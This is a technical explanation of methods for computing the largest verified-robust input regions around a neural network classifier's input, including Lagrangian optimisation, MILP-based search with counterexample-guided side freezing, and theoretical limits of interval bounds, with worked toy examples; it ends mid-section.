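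−Σ log ε_j + Σ λ_r(v_r − y_r) + (ρ/2) Σ (v_r − y_r)².

The last term penalises any violation of the equations, with a weight ρ. The middle term contains one multiplier λ_r per rival, which starts at zero and whose size sets the weight on the margin. For fixed half-widths, the best slack is y_r = max(0, v_r + λ_r/ρ), so gradient descent only has to optimise the half-widths. After each round of descent, the multiplier becomes λ_r + ρ(v_r − y_r). If the proof against rival r failed, v_r is negative and the multiplier becomes more negative, which gives the margin more weight in the next round. If the proof succeeded by a large enough margin, the multiplier returns to zero.

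The toy classifier has a single rival. With ρ = 1 and δ too small to matter, the rounds go as follows.

| Round | Half-widths (a, b) | v | λ after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.683, 1.366) | −0.73 | −0.73 |
| 2 | (0.546, 1.092) | −0.18 | −0.92 |
| 3 | (0.514, 1.028) | −0.06 | −0.97 |
| 4 | (0.505, 1.009) | −0.02 | −0.99 |

The boxes approach (0.5, 1) from outside, and λ approaches −1. At the solution, λ = −1 means that an extra 0.01 of margin would increase the area by about 1%. The multiplier lets ρ stay moderate. Without it, ρ would have to grow without limit to reach the same box, and very large penalties make gradient descent unstable.

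Two further measures keep the descent stable. The logarithm requires positive half-widths, so Liu and colleagues set ε_j = ζ_j² and optimise ζ_j, which may take any value. They also rescale gradients that become too long, which can happen when some ε_j is tiny or ρ is large.

### Why a bad optimiser cannot produce a false proof

None of the four boxes in the table has a proof, because v is negative in every row. To get one, the last step of the algorithm computes the bounds for the current box. If any v_r is negative, it multiplies all the half-widths by 0.99 and checks again. For the box from round 4, one multiplication gives (0.4996, 0.9991), where 2a + b = 1.998, and the proof succeeds.

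The loop always ends if the margin at the input itself exceeds δ, because the bounds on a very small box are close to the true scores at its centre. A box twice as wide as it should be in every direction needs only about 70 multiplications.

The guarantee depends only on this last check. The returned box is robust even if the gradients are wrong, the descent stops at a poor local solution, or the multipliers never settle, because the verifier has proved that box robust. Such problems can only make the box smaller or give it a worse shape. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest a faster version that would optimise with approximate, possibly invalid bounds and switch to valid ones at the end. The speed matters because the full bounding computation otherwise runs at every step of the descent.

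### The experiments of 2019

Liu and colleagues first tested the method on a two-dimensional problem, where the boxes can be plotted. They placed ten random seed points in a square, each with its own label, and gave each of 10,000 further points the label of its nearest seed. A network with two hidden layers of ten neurons learned this task with over 99.9% accuracy. They then drew the uniform and non-uniform boxes for 20 of the points. The non-uniform boxes covered more area, in some cases much more, often because they were slightly narrower in one feature and wider in the other.

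They then tested the method on three image datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, and SVHN, which contains colour photographs of house numbers. Each network had three fully connected hidden layers. For each dataset they trained some networks normally and others by *adversarial training*, in which the network learns from misclassified points that an attack finds near each training image. The attack took 20 steps and could change each pixel by at most 0.1. The table shows half-widths on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, averaged over test images. For a non-uniform box, the half-width is the geometric mean over the image's pixels.

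| Dataset and neurons per layer | Training | Uniform | Non-uniform | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 | normal | 0.0295 | 0.0349 | 1.18 |
| MNIST, 100 | adversarial | 0.0692 | 0.1678 | 2.43 |
| MNIST, 300 | normal | 0.0309 | 0.0350 | 1.13 |
| MNIST, 300 | adversarial | 0.0507 | 0.1404 | 2.77 |
| MNIST, 500 | normal | 0.0319 | 0.0360 | 1.13 |
| MNIST, 500 | adversarial | 0.0436 | 0.1167 | 2.68 |
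| Fashion-MNIST, 1,024 | normal | 0.0134 | 0.0141 | 1.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1,024 | adversarial | 0.0208 | 0.0306 | 1.47 |
| SVHN, 1,024 | normal | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | 3.27 |
| SVHN, 1,024 | adversarial | 0.0054 | 0.0281 | 5.20 |

Non-uniform boxes are larger in every row, but the gain is modest for the normally trained MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks. The SVHN factors are large, but they are relative to very small uniform boxes. The half-widths of those boxes, 0.0022 and 0.0054, are both less than one brightness level, so neither box contains any storable image except the original. For the adversarially trained network, the non-uniform box has a mean half-width between three and four brightness levels.

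### Why adversarially trained networks gain more

Adversarial training raised the factor in all five comparisons. For one MNIST image, Liu and colleagues found that some pixels in the adversarially trained network had half-widths of up to 0.4, four times the change allowed in training, while the uniform half-width was 0.0568. They conclude that this network hardly uses those pixels, so its decision boundary runs almost parallel to their axes. The box can then extend far along these axes while barely reducing the half-widths of the other pixels.

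The gain formula for a linear margin, the arithmetic mean of the weights' absolute values divided by their geometric mean, shows roughly how uneven the sensitivities would have to be. If half of the pixels share one weight and the other half share a smaller one, a gain of 1.13, as for the normally trained network with 300 neurons per layer, requires the smaller weight to be about a third of the larger, and a gain of 2.77 requires it to be about 1/29 of the larger.

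This explanation is plausible, but the widths depend on the verifier as well as on the network. In the toy classifier, separate half-widths gain nothing with an exact verifier. But the relaxation proves uniform boxes only up to a half-width of 2/3, while its best non-uniform box, (0.5, 1), has a geometric mean half-width of 0.71. In a table like the one above, this would appear as a factor of 1.06, all of it due to the verifier. The experiments don't show how much of the factor of 2.77 is due to the verifier, or whether adversarial training also makes the bounds tighter.

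### Separate distances to the left and right

In 2021 Li and colleagues adapted the method to their asymmetric version of the volume problem. Their program, Amoeba, keeps the constraint, the slack variables, the multipliers and the final shrinking step, which now shrinks both the left and the right distances.

Amoeba also uses a different verifier, which applies only interval arithmetic, layer by layer. It handles convolutional layers, in which a small filter slides over the image, without rewriting them as large matrices. This is fast, but it misses cancellations that a linear relaxation would capture.

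For the toy classifier, the best symmetric box that interval arithmetic can prove has half-widths of 0.5 and an area of 1. If the left side can move on its own, it reaches the domain limit at −2, and the best provable box becomes [−2, 0] × [−1, 1], with an area of 4. Using parallel lines instead would prove the same x₁ interval with x₂ between −1.41 and 1.41, an area of 5.7. The true largest box has an area of 8.

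Li and colleagues show a point very close to the decision boundary in their version of the synthetic task. Its uniform box is tiny and its symmetric non-uniform box is hardly larger, but its asymmetric box extends far in the directions away from the boundary.

The image experiments used 2,000 correctly classified examples per dataset. The asymmetric boxes had the highest mean width for every network. The factor of 1.33 from the previous section compares them with Liu and colleagues' boxes on a normally trained Fashion-MNIST network with 100 neurons per layer, where the factor over uniform boxes was 1.41. The published bounds of Liu and colleagues are never looser than interval arithmetic, so if the comparison used them unchanged, asymmetry alone probably contributes more than a factor of 1.33. The additional unknowns added little time, raising the average from 1.41 to 1.51 seconds per image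 for a small MNIST network and from 4.01 to 4.79 seconds for the slowest SVHN network.

### Stopping short of the boundary

Both methods stop when the proof fails, which usually happens before the box reaches a point with another label. The toy box (0.5, 1) is the best provable with the parallel lines, but its true worst-case margin is 0.5. Every side could move outwards by almost a third before the scores tie, and the true largest symmetric box has twice the area.

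Enlarging the box also makes this worse, because more neurons become unstable and the gap between the lines widens. Liu and colleagues note that their bounds loosen as ε grows and as the network gets deeper. Li and colleagues name obtaining tight bounds as the main obstacle to using their method on larger networks.

Some of the loss comes from bounding the two scores separately. Suppose class A has the score x + 1 and class B the score x. The margin is 1 everywhere, so the label never changes. But on the interval [−ε, ε], the lowest score of A is 1 − ε and the highest score of B is ε, so the constraint l_A − u_B ≥ δ already fails at ε = 0.5. Bounding the difference between the scores directly, as Gowal and colleagues do in the last layer, would remove this error.

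### Three points on a line

Other errors of interval arithmetic remain whatever network is used. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves this with three points: −2 and 2, labelled "negative", and 0, labelled "positive". A network classifies them by the sign of its single output. If the label changes halfway between the points, at −1 and 1, the uniform box of radius ε around each point is robust for every ε below 1.

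One network with this behaviour computes

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = 1 − |x|.

On [−ε, ε], each ReLU ranges from 0 to ε, so interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 1 − 2ε and proves the label only for ε below 0.5. Other weights or more layers might allow a proof for larger ε, but the theorem states that no ReLU network of any size or shape lets interval arithmetic prove the label on every box with ε < 1 around all three points.

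The proof assumes that such a network exists. Its output is positive just inside 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it is zero at 1, and likewise at −1. Mirman and colleagues' central result is that if a ReLU network has the same output at several points, the interval bounds for some box strictly inside the smallest box around those points include that output. So for some interval strictly between −1 and 1, the bounds include zero. Some uniform box around 0 with ε < 1 contains this interval. Its bounds are at least as wide, so they also include zero, and the interval proof for that box fails.

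The central result holds for every ReLU network, including one already trained. Suppose a two-class network has a maximal box with a point on each side where the two scores tie. Then some robust box strictly inside it cannot be proved by interval arithmetic, and neither can any box that contains that smaller box. A search like Amoeba therefore cannot get arbitrarily close to such a maximal box, however good its optimiser is.

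The theorem doesn't specify how far away the search must stop. In the three-point example, it is consistent with a network for which interval arithmetic proves every ε up to 0.999. Mirman and colleagues give a quantitative limit only for networks with one hidden layer. They place points 2 apart with alternating labels and require the network to output exactly 1 or −1 at each point. With nine or more points, interval arithmetic cannot prove boxes with ε = 0.5 around all of them for any such network, even though truly robust networks with one hidden layer exist for any number of points.

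The limit for three points does not carry over to linear relaxation. For f(x) = 1 − |x|, the upper lines of the two neurons add up to ε on the interval [−ε, ε], so the relaxation gives the exact lower bound, 1 − ε, and proves every box with ε < 1. With more than one feature, however, relaxation has a similar limit. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that no ReLU network can compute max(x₁, x₂) so that relaxing one neuron at a time gives exact bounds on every box. The result also covers the combined bounds of Liu and colleagues. This is surprising, because the maximum over a box simply occurs where both features are at their upper ends. Like the three-point theorem, the result shows that the bounds cannot all be exact but does not establish how large the error must be.

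### Networks that intervals can almost prove

An earlier theorem seems to conflict with this. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) prove in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that, for any continuous function on a bounded, closed domain and any tolerance δ > 0, some ReLU network approximates the function to within δ. On every box in the domain, that network's lower and upper interval bounds are also within δ of the function's minimum and maximum on the box.

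The two theorems are consistent because δ must be positive. For the function 1 − |x|, the second theorem provides a network whose interval bounds prove the label on every box around 0 with ε < 1 − δ. δ can be 0.01 or 0.0001, but some boxes always remain, and the three-point theorem concerns exactly those.

The construction divides the function's range into thin horizontal slices and builds a small network for each. Each network can only output values between the bottom and the top of its slice, so the interval error in one slice is at most the slice's thickness. At most four slices contribute an error on any box. Each slice's network consists of bumps on a fine grid over the input domain. Each bump is 1 on a certain block of the grid and drops to 0 just outside it.

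The precision of interval arithmetic depends on how a network computes its function, not only on the function itself. Baader and colleagues give two networks that compute the same function, whose output ranges from 0 to 1 for inputs in [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives exactly this range for one network, but 0 to 1.5 for the other.

The theorem implies that a trained network has a substitute with nearly the same scores, and that interval arithmetic works almost as well on the substitute as a complete verifier does on the original. It does not improve the interval bounds on the original, which can be as loose as before. A proof for the substitute carries over to the original only with a further proof that their scores are close enough throughout the box.

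Building the substitute is also hard. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi et al., 2020) extends the existence theorem from ReLU to most common activation functions, but its construction, like the original one, grows exponentially with the number of features. For an MNIST image, even a grid that splits each pixel's range in two has about 10²³⁶ cells.

Wang and colleagues also show that a cleverer construction would not avoid the difficulty in general. For a network whose output always lies between 0 and 1, estimating the lowest and highest outputs to within δ is NP-hard for any δ below 1/2. For larger δ, answering 1/2 for both is always accurate enough. A single pass of interval arithmetic on a substitute network would give these estimates, so an efficient way of building compact substitutes would solve an NP-hard problem efficiently. Bringing a box closer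 to the boundary of a given network therefore requires a tighter verifier, which takes more computation.

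## Adding the worst-case margin to the objective

An exact verifier finds the true worst-case margin if it has enough time, so a box can grow right up to the boundary. But Liu and colleagues' search cannot use one, because it needs the derivative of the proved bound with respect to every half-width. A MILP solver tries settings of the switches, rules most of them out and returns a number, so it provides no formula to differentiate. MaRVeL, a system that Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen presented in January 2023, does use a MILP verifier. It takes its search directions from the network, at the points where the verifier finds the margin lowest.

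### From every point to one number

A box around an input x of class c is defined by its lower and upper bounds l₁, u₁, …, l_d, u_d. The classifier must assign label c to every point in the box. A numerical optimiser cannot handle this constraint directly, because it covers infinitely many points and because the label changes only in jumps, which gives the optimiser no slope to follow.

Every point has label c exactly when every margin in the box is positive, so Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen require only that the smallest one, the worst-case margin, be positive. Writing m(x′) for the margin at a point x′, the condition becomes

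R(l, u) > 0, where R(l, u) = min m(x′) over all x′ in the box.

So far the condition is still exact. The next step changes the problem, because it moves R from the constraint into the objective:

maximise S(l, u) + λ · R(l, u)

subject to lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every feature i.

S is the size of the box and λ is a positive weight. MaRVeL's implementation supports only one size measure, the sum of widths. The only remaining constraint is that the box contain the input x. If an update pushes a side past x, MaRVeL sets that side back to x.

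The search starts from the box that contains only x. Each iteration tries to prove that the classifier keeps its label on the current box, then moves the box's sides a short distance.

### Finding the weakest points

For a classifier with ten classes, a full proof takes nine MILPs, one per rival class. MaRVeL avoids many of them by first running DeepPoly, which gives a lower bound on the margin against each rival. If the bound is positive, no input in the box can get that rival's label, so the rival needs no MILP. In a small box, DeepPoly often rules out every rival. In that case, MaRVeL keeps the one with the lowest bound, because it needs at least one rival to get a direction.

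For each remaining rival, a MILP solver finds the lowest margin against that rival in the box and a weakest point, where that margin occurs. MaRVeL uses the weakest points for all the remaining rivals, not just the one with the lowest margin, because a box that moves away from the nearest boundary could otherwise run into another boundary that is almost as close.

### The network's gradient in place of the verifier's

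One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradient of the margin at a weakest point, which is how fast the margin changes as each feature moves. This doesn't require differentiating the solver.

Danskin's theorem (1967) explains why the gradient at a single point can show how the minimum over a whole box changes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) applies the theorem to training. To reduce the loss under the worst alteration of an image, one finds that alteration, holds it fixed, and takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The worst alteration may shift as the weights change, but to first order the shift does not affect the worst-case loss.

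The theorem needs a substitution because the network is fixed here and the set of allowed alterations changes, the reverse of training. We can write each feature as xᵢ = lᵢ + tᵢ(uᵢ − lᵢ), with tᵢ between 0 and 1. The tᵢ now range over a fixed set, and the sides lᵢ and uᵢ appear only in the formula. If gᵢ is the derivative of the margin with respect to feature i at the weakest point, the derivative of R is tᵢgᵢ for the upper side and (1 − tᵢ)gᵢ for the lower side. A weakest point on the upper side has tᵢ = 1, so the derivative is gᵢ for the upper side and zero for the lower side, because moving the lower side doesn't move a point on the upper side.

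MaRVeL uses a cruder rule that gives both sides of the feature the full gᵢ, so the margin term moves both sides in the same direction by the same amount.

If several points are weakest at once, each has its own gradient. For convex problems, the theorem as stated in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) makes every weighted average of these gradients a valid generalised gradient. Following just one of them can lower the worst-case margin. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the same problem in training, where a step based on one worst example can increase the worst-case loss. For a box, suppose two weakest points have gradients (−1, −2) and (−1, 2). Shifting the box by a small multiple t of the first gradient raises the margin at the first point by about 5t but lowers it at the second by about 3t. Shifting it along the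 average, (−1, 0), raises both.

MaRVeL also averages, but gives a point with margin r a weight proportional to e⁻ʳ. For two points with margins of 0.1 and 1.1, the weights are 73% and 27%, so the point closer to the boundary has more influence.

An earlier version of the system, *VeNuS* (2022), found directions in two ways. One used the verifier as a black box, so it worked with any verifier. The other extended an existing verifier to compute the gradient of its own result. The simplest way to get a direction from a black box is to move each side slightly and verify again after each move, which takes 1,568 calls per step for an MNIST image. Using weakest points takes only one round of verification. VeNuS produced boxes with an average width 1.28 times that of uniform boxes and 2.49 times that of boxes from another non-uniform method.

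### One step on the toy classifier

The parallel-line relaxation had to stop at the toy box [−0.5, 0.5] × [−1, 1], but the true worst-case margin there is 0.5, so the box can still grow.

The weakest points are the two right-hand corners, (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1). At the first, only the neuron for x₁ + x₂ is active, so the margin is 2 − x₁ − x₂ and its gradient is (−1, −1). At the second, only the other neuron is active and the gradient is (−1, 1). Both margins are 0.5, so the two points have equal weights and the gradients average to (−1, 0).

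When size is the sum of widths, the size gradient is +1 for every upper side and −1 for every lower side. The weight λ is 1.4 here, from a formula given below. MaRVeL adds the two terms, scales the result to length 1 and multiplies it by a small step length, here 0.1. The sides then move as follows.

| Side | Size term | Margin term | Sum | New position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, −0.5 | −1 | −1.4 | −2.4 | −0.585 |
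| Right, 0.5 | +1 | −1.4 | −0.4 | 0.486 |
| Bottom, −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1.036 |
| Top, 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 1.036 |

The right side, where the weakest points are, moves inwards slightly. The left side moves outwards six times as far, and the top and bottom move outwards by equal distances. The sum of widths rises from 3 to 3.142, while the worst-case margin drops from 0.5 to 0.479. A step of the same length with the size term alone would move every side out by 0.05. This would add 0.2 to the sum of widths but reduce the margin by 0.1, almost five times the drop with both terms.

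The margin term only moves the box to the left, and all the growth comes from the size term. This is true for any network when the size is the sum of widths, because the margin term adds the same number to lᵢ and uᵢ, so uᵢ − lᵢ doesn't change unless one side hits a limit.

The top and bottom get zeros because the two corners have opposite gradients in x₂, which cancel in the average. But moving both the top and bottom out by one unit lowers the margin by a full unit, as much as moving the right side out by one unit. Danskin's theorem with the substitution gives derivatives of 0 for the left side and −1 for the right. Under it, the margin falls by half a unit for each unit that the top or bottom moves out. With these derivatives and λ scaled in the same way, the step would raise the margin by 0.035 but add only 0.064 to the sum of widths. MaRVeL's rule is less accurate as a derivative, but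 it adds more than twice as much to that sum in this example.

If the weight and step length stay the same and the left side stops at the edge of the domain, the box after 23 steps is about [−2, 0.17] × [−1.82, 1.82], with 0.01 of margin left. Its widths sum to 5.81, and the highest possible sum is 6. With the size term alone, the box reaches the boundary on the fifth step, when its widths sum to only 4.

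The same movement occurs in the two-dimensional example from the second section, where the input is (0.075, 0.93). The box was [0.075, 0.32] × [0.75, 1] after 25 steps and [0.075, 0.61] × [0.65, 1] after 55. A boundary with class 8 lay just beyond the lower left corner, and the margin gradient there pointed up and to the right, so the box grew to the right while clipping held its left side at the input. By step 86 the right side was also close to a boundary, with class 6, and weakest points for both classes contributed to the direction. This is why the final box extends 0.803 to the right of the input and only 0.01 to the left.

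### How strongly to weigh the margin

A step in the margin and a step in the size have no common unit. Multiplying all class scores by 10 would change no label, yet it would make every margin gradient ten times as long. MaRVeL therefore recomputes λ at every iteration from the lengths of the two gradients:

λ = λ₀ · ‖∇S‖ / ‖∇R‖.

The margin term is then always λ₀ times as long as the size term, whatever the scale of the scores. In the toy step the size gradient (−1, 1, −1, 1) has length 2 and the margin gradient (−1, −1, 0, 0) has length √2. With λ₀ = 0.99, the value used in the experiments, λ = 0.99 · 2/√2 = 1.4. (The exponential weights do not have this protection. For margins of 0.1 and 1.1 the weights are 73% and 27%, but after multiplying the scores by 10 the first point has practically all the weight.)

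For the sum of widths, the formula simplifies to λ = λ₀/q, where q is the root mean square of the gᵢ, a kind of average sensitivity. The size term moves each side outwards at speed 1. For feature i, the margin term pushes inwards, at speed λ₀|gᵢ|/q, the side that lies in the direction of falling margin. With λ₀ close to 1, that side therefore moves inwards overall if the feature is more sensitive than this average. If the feature is less sensitive, both sides move outwards.

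This also shows why very small and very large values of λ₀ work poorly. With 784 pixels, no |gᵢ| can exceed √784 · q = 28q. At λ₀ = 0.01, the margin term therefore has a speed of at most 0.28, so it can slow a side down but never reverse it. At λ₀ = 10, a pixel with just over a tenth of the average sensitivity makes a side move inward. The box also grows slowly at this setting, because each step has a fixed length and most of it moves the box instead of widening it. Before any clipping, the sum of widths grows at 1/√(1 + λ₀²) times its speed without the margin term, which is 71% for λ₀ = 0.99 and 10% for λ₀ = 10.

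Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tested seven starting values of λ₀, from 0.01 to 10, on 50 MNIST images and a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. Values near 1 gave the widest boxes. They report this test for only one small network, so the best value elsewhere could differ. Still, the scaling by gradient lengths makes a value near 1 a sensible first guess.

λ₀ does not stay at its starting value. MaRVeL multiplies it by a constant below 1 whenever a proof fails or the box has grown by less than a set threshold since the last proof. Growth slows once a fast-moving side can go no further. In the toy classifier, for instance, the sum of widths grows by 0.142 per step until the left side reaches −2, and by only 0.057 per step after that, because the right side is still retreating. A smaller λ₀ slows the retreat and in the end reverses it. The search ends when λ₀ falls below a minimum, or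 earlier if failed proofs and domain limits have fixed every side in place.

### A weighted sum is not a constraint

Liu and colleagues also give the margin a weight, but they use it to enforce a constraint. If the proof fails, their multiplier increases this weight in the next round, until the box satisfies the constraint. MaRVeL lowers the weight after a failure. It can do this because it discards the failed box, returns to the last one with a proof and stops some of the sides from moving outwards again. The lower weight then makes the objective favour growth in the remaining sides.

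The weighted sum has known weaknesses as a statement of the problem. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed weights for requirements that a solution must meet. A weight sets the rate at which one quantity is traded for another, but it does not fix the level of either. The toy classifier shows how abrupt the effect can be. Suppose λ is constant and the optimiser exactly maximises the sum of widths plus λ times the worst-case margin.

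| λ | Best box | Sum of widths | Worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | [−2, 2] × [−2, 2] | 8 | −2 |
| Between 1 and 2 | [−2, 0] × [−2, 2] | 6 | 0 |
| Above 2 | [−2, 0] × [0, 0] | 2 | 2 |

When λ is below 1, the best box is the whole domain, which contains many points with the other label. When λ is above 2, the margin has so much weight that the best box has no width in x₂. Between 1 and 2, the best box is the largest one on which the label holds, up to the tie. No value of λ reliably gives the largest box with a worst-case margin of at least 1. At λ = 2 that box ties with others, and at every other value one of the boxes in the table is better.

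The toy classifier is a favourable case because its worst-case margin is concave in the sides. For problems of this kind, Ramirez and colleagues prove that some weight makes the constrained solution also optimise the weighted sum, if that solution has Lagrange multipliers. For other problems, there may be no such weight. Their example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. The solution is x = arcsin ε, but the weighted sum is smallest at 0 or π/2 whatever the weight. A trained network's worst-case margin need not be concave in the sides, so no fixed λ is certain to lead to the largest robust box.

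MaRVeL does not depend on finding such a λ. It changes λ at every iteration, so it never maximises one fixed objective, and it uses the weighted sum only to choose a direction for the next short step. The optimum may be a box like the first in the table, but this does not affect soundness, because MaRVeL sends every candidate to the verifier and returns the last one proved robust. The starting box contains only x, so it is robust if the network classifies x correctly. MaRVeL grows its box from inside and can stop at any time with a proved box, whereas Liu and colleagues approach the solution from outside and obtain their proof by shrinking the box at the end.

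### Giving up some precision for speed

The solver runs at every iteration and takes most of the running time. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen solve the MILPs for different rivals in parallel and speed up each one in two ways, both of which can make the result less precise.

The first is a *partial* MILP, in which only some neurons get a binary switch and the others keep DeepPoly's linear bounds. MaRVeL gives switches to at most 200 neurons per layer, those with the widest range between lower and upper bound. In networks with 50 or 100 neurons per layer, every neuron gets a switch, so the encoding stays exact. In larger networks, the computed worst-case margin may be too low, so the verifier may reject a robust box, but it cannot accept one that isn't robust.

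The range alone is a rough guide to which neurons matter. In the toy box [−0.5, 0.5] × [−1, 1], both neurons have the same range. If both are relaxed, the lower bound on the margin is 0. Giving only one a switch leaves the bound at 0, because the relaxed neuron can output 0.5 at a corner where its true output is 0. Giving both a switch raises the bound to the true value, 0.5.

Liao and colleagues choose the neurons more carefully. They first solve the fully relaxed problem and compare each neuron's output in that solution with the output it should have. They then estimate how much of the difference reaches the value they want to bound. On one CIFAR-10 image, 4 neurons chosen this way gave bounds as tight as 24 chosen by range times outgoing weight. On the 500-neuron network from the first section, α,β-CROWN alone left half of the images undecided after up to 2,000 seconds each. A short run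 of α,β-CROWN followed by many small partial MILPs left 13% undecided, at an average of 46 seconds per image. For a large network, a partial MILP can be more precise in practice than a full one. On the same CIFAR-10 image, a full MILP that reached its time limit gave worse bounds than a partial one that took less than a tenth of the time.

MaRVeL's other shortcut is a limit of 100 seconds per MILP, after which the solver returns the best solution it has found so far. A solver that runs out of time has both the lowest margin it has found at any point and a lower bound on the margin across the whole box. Only the lower bound can prove that the box is robust. For example, the toy box with a = b = 1.1 has a worst-case margin of −0.2, but a solver that has tried only the point (0.5, 0) has found no margin below 1. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen write that neither shortcut affects soundness, which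 is true of the time limit as long as the lower bound is used to decide whether the box is robust.

The time limit can also make the direction unreliable, because the best point found so far may not be a weakest point. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a suboptimal point may give a useless direction, and describes a case where the gradient there is zero and the search cannot proceed. The toy classifier has such points too. At (−0.5, 0), both neurons are inactive and the gradient is (0, 0), which gives no information about the danger on the right.

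Successive boxes differ very little, so solving each MILP from scratch repeats a lot of work. In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much time a solver saves by starting from the search tree of an earlier, similar problem. They used uniform boxes of different sizes around the same MNIST image. When both boxes were robust, the average time on their smallest network fell from 538 to 16 seconds. When neither was robust, reusing the tree increased the time from 142 to 731 seconds on the one network where they tested this. Their general-purpose solver, SYMPHONY, lacks the special techniques of leading verifiers, so the savings may be smaller with other solvers. Reuse would still be worth trying in a search like MaRVeL's, which mostly moves from one robust box to a slightly different one.

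The old search tree also gives a lower bound on the new optimum without more solving. In the toy classifier, the four settings of the switches give margins of at least 2, 2 − 2u₁, 2 − u₁ − u₂ and 2 − u₁ + l₂, and the smallest of these is a valid lower bound for every box. For the box after the step above, it is 2 − 0.486 − 1.036, or about 0.479, which equals the true worst-case margin. The expressions are linear in the sides, so an optimiser could use their slopes even though the solver cannot be differentiated. MaRVeL would need a change before it could use these bounds. Bosman and colleagues explain that the old bounds remain valid if only the constants on the right-hand side of the constraints change, but MaRVeL recomputes each neuron's L and U for every new box, and these also multiply the switches on the left-hand side.

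## Using counterexamples to decide when a side must stop growing

Eventually, one of MaRVeL's steps takes the box across a class boundary. The verifier then finds a counterexample, and MaRVeL returns to the last verified box. If it simply tried again from there, it would propose almost the same box and get almost the same counterexample. Some sides therefore have to stop growing permanently, and the counterexample's position helps narrow down which sides.

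In a uniform box, all sides share one size ε, so there is no need to choose which side to stop. If the search of Elsaleh and colleagues tests ε = 0.1 and finds a counterexample in which no feature differs from the input by more than 0.07, the upper end of the search range drops straight to 0.07. With 2d free sides, a counterexample often lies beyond several of them at once, and stopping any one of these is enough to exclude it, so the search must choose which.

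MaRVeL's way of choosing comes from *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, originally a method for writing programs automatically. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) describes how it works. A person supplies a program with gaps, a learner fills them, and a verifier looks for an input on which the completed program is wrong. The learner then refills the gaps so that the program also handles this input, and the loop repeats until the verifier finds no more errors. In MaRVeL, the gaps are the positions of the 2d sides.

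### The sides responsible for a counterexample

Suppose the last proved box has the interval [lᵢ, uᵢ] for each feature i, and the failed candidate contains a counterexample z. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen count the upper side of feature i as responsible for z if zᵢ > uᵢ, and the lower side if zᵢ < lᵢ. At least one side is always responsible, because otherwise z would lie in the proved box.

*Freezing* a side means fixing it at its last proved position for the rest of the search. Freezing any one responsible side keeps z out of every later box. It loses little width because the steps are small. MaRVeL could instead put the side just short of z, which would leave slightly more width, but in practice this did not exclude the other counterexamples close to z. MaRVeL also freezes a side when a proved box reaches the domain limit on that side.

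A side that moved inwards in the last step can't be responsible for a counterexample, because the whole candidate lies within that side's old position. The margin term pulls in the sides of the most sensitive features, so the sides that MaRVeL freezes will often belong to less sensitive features.

### Freezing as few sides as possible, or all of them

In the toy classifier, the margin is 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Suppose the last proved box is [−2, 0.5] × [−1.35, 1.35], with a worst-case margin of 0.15, and λ₀ is so small that every free side moves outwards by about 0.1. The left side is already at the domain limit. The next candidate, [−2, 0.6] × [−1.45, 1.45], has a worst-case margin of −0.05, which occurs at both right-hand corners. The right and top sides are responsible for the counterexample (0.6, 1.45), and the right and bottom sides for (0.6, −1.45).

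A *hitting set* is a set of sides that includes at least one responsible side for every counterexample. One rule freezes a hitting set with the fewest sides, here the right side alone. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen call this set minimal, a word that often has a weaker meaning. In *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025), a hitting set is minimal if removing any member means it is no longer a hitting set. The top and bottom sides together also meet this definition. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) calls a hitting set with the fewest members *minimum*.

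The other rule freezes the *union*, which is every side responsible for at least one counterexample. Here those are the right, top and bottom sides. If the search continues in steps of 0.1, the two rules produce these boxes.

| Sides frozen after the failed proof | Final box | Sum of widths |
|---|---|---|
| Right (fewest possible) | [−2, 0.5] × [−1.45, 1.45] | 5.4 |
| Top and bottom | [−2, 0.6] × [−1.35, 1.35] | 5.3 |
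| Right, top and bottom (union) | [−2, 0.5] × [−1.35, 1.35] | 5.2 |

The union ends the search immediately, although the top and bottom could each have moved out to almost 1.5. With smaller steps, the difference would shrink towards zero, because the right-hand corners of the last proved box would already be almost on the boundary.

The union can also stop a side far too early, whatever the step size. Suppose the last proved box is [−2, 0.99] × [−0.3, 0.3] and every free side moves out by 0.02. The margin is −0.02 along the entire right edge of the new box, regardless of x₂, so the solver could return any point on that edge. If it happens to return the corner (1.01, 0.32), the top side counts as responsible and the union freezes it at 0.3, even though the top could move out to almost 1.01 with the right side at 0.99.

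Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen nevertheless use the union, because a counterexample usually has others nearby. Freezing one side excludes the counterexample the solver found, but the next candidate often contains another, and the proved box doesn't grow in the meantime. If each failed proof froze only one of an MNIST box's 1,568 sides and took 2.3 seconds, freezing them all would take about an hour.

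They also tried the smallest hitting set and a rule that freezes sides according to how often they are responsible. These less restrictive rules needed many more iterations to freeze all the necessary sides. With a one-hour limit, the boxes from these rules reached at most 80% of the union's average width. A time limit favours the rule that needs the fewest calls to the verifier, so the comparison does not show which rule would give the widest boxes without a limit.

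### Leaving the choice open

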